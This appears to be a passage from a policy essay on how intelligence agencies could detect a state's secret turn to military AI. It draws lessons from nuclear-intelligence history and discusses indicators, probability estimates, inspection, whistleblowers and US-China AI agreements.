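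Pledges about military AI are less informative, because they are becoming routine. In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered American agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". A foreign analyst who treated every such order as a sign of a secret turn would raise many false alarms. A government's promise to do something that hurt its civilian users, such as reserving a share of the country's chips for the armed forces, would be more informative.

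### Indicators and the people who read them

An intelligence service that reveals an indicator should assume that the other state will then try to hide it, as India did after seeing the American ambassador's photograph. Many indicators of military AI are already public. Chinese officers can read the news reports about their procurement notices, and Epoch AI has published its method for estimating a data centre's size from its cooling fans.

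But hiding a sign can have drawbacks. The PLA presumably publishes notices partly to find suppliers, and some of the newer companies that win its contracts might never hear of work that wasn't advertised. It also can't easily hide the heat from 80,000 chips. The office should therefore record, for each sign, whether the other side knows about it and what the other side would lose by hiding it. The office should not be reassured by the absence of a sign that the other side knows about and can easily hide.

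The office needs money to examine material as well as to collect it. In 1974 nobody had studied the satellite pictures of the Thar Desert, and in 1998 the agencies gathered more than they could read. The same could easily happen with AI, since the platform that carries the PLA's notices posts about 25,000 notices a day.

Language models can now do the first reading cheaply. If a notice averages 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments), a day's notices total 50 million tokens. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) lists a price of $1.74 per million tokens of input for V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so reading everything would cost about $87 a day. An intelligence service could run the model on its own computers, because DeepSeek publishes the weights. People would still have to decide what a change in the notices meant, and another state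 could plant false notices just as cheaply.

At each political turning point, someone should write the best case against the office's current view, to counter mirror-imaging. Mirror-imaging could mislead analysts of AI in either direction. An American who remembers Google's employees forcing the company out of Project Maven might assume that Chinese engineers could do the same. Another might see Washington hurrying to put AI into military service and assume that Beijing must be doing so in secret.

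Whoever argues the contrary view should have to name a sign that would show the office was wrong, and a collector should then have to look for it. If the argument were only filed as a memo, analysts could ignore it and still say they had considered it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel for dissent in which managers must resolve an objection instead of just receiving it, and a surrogate argues the case so that the objector can stay anonymous. The proposal concerns safety worries inside an AI project, but it would also suit a junior analyst who disagrees with the official line.

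Finally, the office should report its judgment as a number, say exactly what the number refers to, and give the chance that it would have missed a real turn. In 1972 officials could not agree whether "roughly even" odds referred to an Indian test or to a decision to test. With military AI, the chance of a miss will be a guess, because nobody has measured how often analysts detect such turns. Writing the guess down still lets colleagues challenge it, and it warns readers who might otherwise assume that a lack of evidence means there has been no turn.

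### A worked example

Suppose the office is watching a state with several strong AI companies, and starts by estimating a 5 per cent chance that the state will make the turn this year. Analysts could get a rough figure like this by counting past cases. If they had watched five similar countries for four years without seeing a turn, they would have no events in 20 country-years. A standard rule for events that have never been observed is to add one to the number of events and two to the number of country-years, which gives 1 in 22, or 4.5 per cent. That figure would be too low if one of those countries had made the turn without the analysts noticing.

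Analysts can add evidence more easily if they express the chance as odds, because each new sign multiplies the odds. A 5 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 19.

| Evidence | Multiplier | Odds of a turn | Chance of a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| A new government has pledged itself to military AI | 4 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| A leading laboratory stops publishing | 2 | 8 to 19 | 30% |
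| Satellite images look unremarkable | 0.9 | 7.2 to 19 | 27% |

Each multiplier compares how often a sign appears when a state makes the turn with how often it appears when a state does not. The pledge would get a multiplier of 4 if 60 per cent of governments that made the turn had given one, against 15 per cent of the others. Publication might stop in 30 per cent of turns and 15 per cent of other cases, which gives a multiplier of 2. If satellite images would show something odd in 20 per cent of turns and 11 per cent of other cases, they would look unremarkable in 80 per cent and 89 per cent, so unremarkable images would get a multiplier of about 0.9 (80 divided by 89).

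Analysts can find out much more easily how often a sign appears without a turn to military AI than how often it appears with one. For the first, they can count the governments that have promised military AI, or the laboratories that have gone quiet for commercial reasons. The second requires a set of known turns, and the public record has none, so analysts would have to rely on nuclear history and informed guesses.

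Even so, counting the ordinary cases limits how large the multiplier can be. If half of the governments that never make the turn give such pledges, the multiplier is at most 2, even if every government that makes the turn gives one. The final estimate would then be 16 per cent instead of 27.

The satellite images make little difference to the estimate because a civilian data centre can take on military work without looking any different. If satellites could detect 80 per cent of turns to military AI and gave false alarms in 10 per cent of other cases, the same unremarkable images would have cut the estimate from 30 per cent to about 9 per cent.

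Multiplying also assumes that the signs are independent, and they may not be. A nationalist government might tighten secrecy throughout the technology industry whether or not it planned a turn. Suppose that after such a pledge, publication stops in 40 per cent of turns and 30 per cent of other cases. The multiplier for the halt then falls from 2 to 1.33, and the final estimate to 20 per cent. Analysts should therefore ask how surprising each new sign is given what they already know. Two signs together can also be stronger evidence than the calculation allows for, for example if the laboratory stops publishing only on the subject the government has named.

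Given these doubts, it would be more honest to tell a minister that the chance of a turn is between 15 and 30 per cent, and that the satellite images would reveal one only about one time in five.

### What each level could justify

If there is a 17 per cent chance that a state is turning to military AI, a measure is worth taking when its expense and harm are less than about a sixth of the loss it would avert. Hiring a few more analysts would easily meet that test. Sanctions probably would not, because they would punish an innocent state more than four times out of five.

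| Chance of a turn | Reasonable responses | Too early for |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Keep counts of notices, papers and chip imports; draft response plans | A formal protest |
| 17% | Assign more analysts, seek informants, compare evidence with allies | A public warning |
| About 30% | Brief ministers, question the other government privately, secure one's own networks faster | Sanctions or a matching programme |
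| Well above 50% | Limit exports, apply pressure jointly with allies | Steps that nobody can reverse |

These levels should be a guide, not a legal trigger like the annual certification that Pakistan had no bomb. A series of small steps, agreed before any evidence arrives, gives officials less reason to adjust the estimate to suit the policy.

### What agreed access would add

Bollfrass found that stricter nuclear inspections went with more accurate intelligence. That is encouraging, although it may be partly because governments with nothing to hide are both easier to judge and more willing to admit inspectors. No international body inspects data centres yet, and no number of chips indicates a military programme as clearly as 8 kilograms of plutonium indicates a possible bomb.

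A modest first step would be for states to declare their large data centres. A new data centre is a poor indicator today, but one missing from a state's list would be a much better indicator. Baker and colleagues divide the checking into confirming that declared computing follows the rules and confirming that nobody is doing undeclared work. Intelligence services could help most with the second task, and could use the list to see which sites they could leave to inspectors.

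Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors with enough physical access could often make up for technology that isn't ready. They describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its work and shows that the unexplained chip time is too little for a violation.

Compute accounting could rule out a large secret project, but not a small one. A site with the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, like Huawei's at Horinger, has about 710 million chip-hours a year. Even if inspectors could account for 99.99 per cent of them, about 71,000 would remain unaccounted for. Training a model with 70 billion weights from scratch takes roughly 4.4 million chip-hours, far more than that. But adapting such a model takes only about 30, so a state could do it more than 2,000 times with the unaccounted hours. After a clean inspection, an analyst should therefore think it much less likely that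 the site has trained a new military model, but only slightly less likely that it has adapted an existing one. American inspectors at Dimona were too reassured by what they had been able to check.

Protection for whistleblowers would need little new technology. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff could offer some assurance with relatively little preparation, and Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective. Both methods should work much better against large projects. Suppose each insider has one chance in a thousand of reporting a secret project in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 1,254 people, the number Google DeepMind credited for its Gemini models, would have a 71 per cent chance of being exposed that year, compared with 2 per cent for a project with 20 people. If legal protection doubled each insider's chance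 of reporting, the chances of exposure would rise to 92 and 4 per cent.

Insiders influence one another, so the real figures would differ, and a state that punished informants severely would lower them all. Protection promised by a government that is cheating is worth very little, so an agreement would need to give employees a safe way to report to someone outside the country.

Even a failed negotiation could produce evidence, as India's refusal to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation in itself. With AI, a government may refuse only because it wants to protect trade secrets, the reason South Africa gave for limiting inspection of its enrichment plant. A refusal to list large data centres that satellites can already see would be more revealing.

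Washington would have to grant other states the same access. In the June memorandum, Trump also ordered agencies to help American companies protect their most advanced AI from adversaries, and foreign inspectors would make that harder. Baker and colleagues therefore look for ways to check compliance with the rules without exposing the models or data.

### How governments assess foreign AI now

Governments don't have such access, but they can test the models that foreign companies release. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and judged it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's figure is probably more accurate, because it had committed to its tests in advance and some of them were not public.

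Allies have also started to do this work together. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the release of Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot, another Chinese company. The model completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Such cooperation is a clear improvement on 1972, when the State Department would not show its reports about India even to Canada.

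These tests measure only what a released model can do. They can't show whether a company has reserved a better model for the army, or how the army uses the released one. Analysts who relied on them would be inferring a government's intentions from its capabilities, the mistake behind many false nuclear alarms.

Politicians can also use the results for their own purposes. In a NIST announcement of CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report was clear that "American AI dominates". Nothing suggests that this affected the testing, but an office that has to raise alarms is badly placed in an agency whose minister wants good news.

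In its annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) describes China as the most capable competitor in AI and says China aims to replace the United States as the global leader by 2030. The assessment's AI section doesn't estimate the chance of a sudden turn to secret military work, though a classified version might. In a passage on weapons of mass destruction, the agencies acknowledge that dual-use technologies make emerging capabilities harder to detect.

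Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that AI featured much more prominently in the assessment than in the previous two years, and that the agencies treated it mainly as something that affects every other threat. That is a fair description, but if every office handles AI as part of its other work, the agencies can easily end up with no one responsible for it.

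Trump's June memorandum partly deals with this. It makes foreign AI, from chips to government policy, a priority for the Director of National Intelligence, and requires the secretary of state to plan how to share the findings with allies. That addresses the complaint made in 1974 and 1998 that the subject ranked too low. But the published text does not make anyone responsible for judging whether a particular country has turned to military AI, and a priority this broad may not draw much extra attention to that question.

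When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

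Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not start major military action by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

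So far these agreements do little to help detect a turn to military AI. A government could secretly give its army priority on the country's best models without breaking the pledge, as long as a person still approved every attack. Nobody has suggested that it would have to report the turn as an incident either. Each side can ask questions in the talks, but the answers will be assurances like those India gave in April 1998, and they deserve as little weight. Exchanging testing methods might be more useful, because it could show who does the testing and what they look for.

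American export controls may be making China's AI harder to watch. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. If a Chinese company switches from renting chips abroad to using Chinese-made chips at home, foreign analysts have no rental or customs records to study. The controls may still be worthwhile if they slow a military programme enough.

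### Where the lessons may not apply

An intelligence service can miss a state's decision to turn to military AI and still give a useful warning, if it detects the work before the state can use the results. In 1962 the CIA gave no strategic warning that the Soviet Union would send missiles to Cuba, but American analysts identified the missiles before they were operational. Bollfrass thinks this probably made a peaceful outcome more likely. Most armed forces would want months of trials and training before relying on a new AI system, which would leave a service some time to detect the work.

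Cyberattacks are the main exception. In one of ten attempts in the British and American tests, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder, but a state could try one on the day it received such a model. A government can't count on being warned in time, so it has to secure its networks beforehand.

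False alarms could also speed up an arms race. If Washington responded to a suspected Chinese turn by rushing its own models into secret military use, Beijing's analysts would have a real American turn to report. Trump's June memorandum already cites competitors' military AI as a reason to move faster. If an alarm has a 27 per cent chance of being correct, a government that started a matching programme in response would be reacting to a turn that wasn't happening nearly three times out of four. Private and defensive first steps reduce this danger but don't remove it, because an alarm can leak, as one did in December 1995.

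The political scientist Richard Betts argued in a 1978 article that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence about intentions is ambiguous, leaders tend to see what they expect, and reforms create problems of their own. Officials who receive more warnings may stop listening to them, for example, and a permanent devil's advocate can become a ritual.

Betts is probably right that no procedure will prevent every surprise, and some states could turn to military AI undetected however well the office works. But failures can become less frequent, as they did in American estimates of nuclear intentions after 1958. His argument is also a good reason to fund defences that work without warning.

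Nuclear weapons may also be the wrong comparison. The advice about responsibility and unread material would apply to almost any subject, but the emphasis on large sites and scarce materials comes from nuclear work. Biological weapons may be closer to AI in this respect, because a civilian laboratory can produce them with fairly ordinary equipment. In the 1970s and 1980s the Soviet Union ran a huge illegal weapons programme behind Biopreparat, an organisation that also did civilian medical work. Western governments were suspicious, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they did not understand the scale of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

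The Biopreparat case is a stronger argument than India's for recruiting informants and protecting whistleblowers, and for not relying too heavily on pictures of data centres. Biopreparat had operated for about fifteen years before an informant exposed it, so a government might have to wait a long time for the right one.
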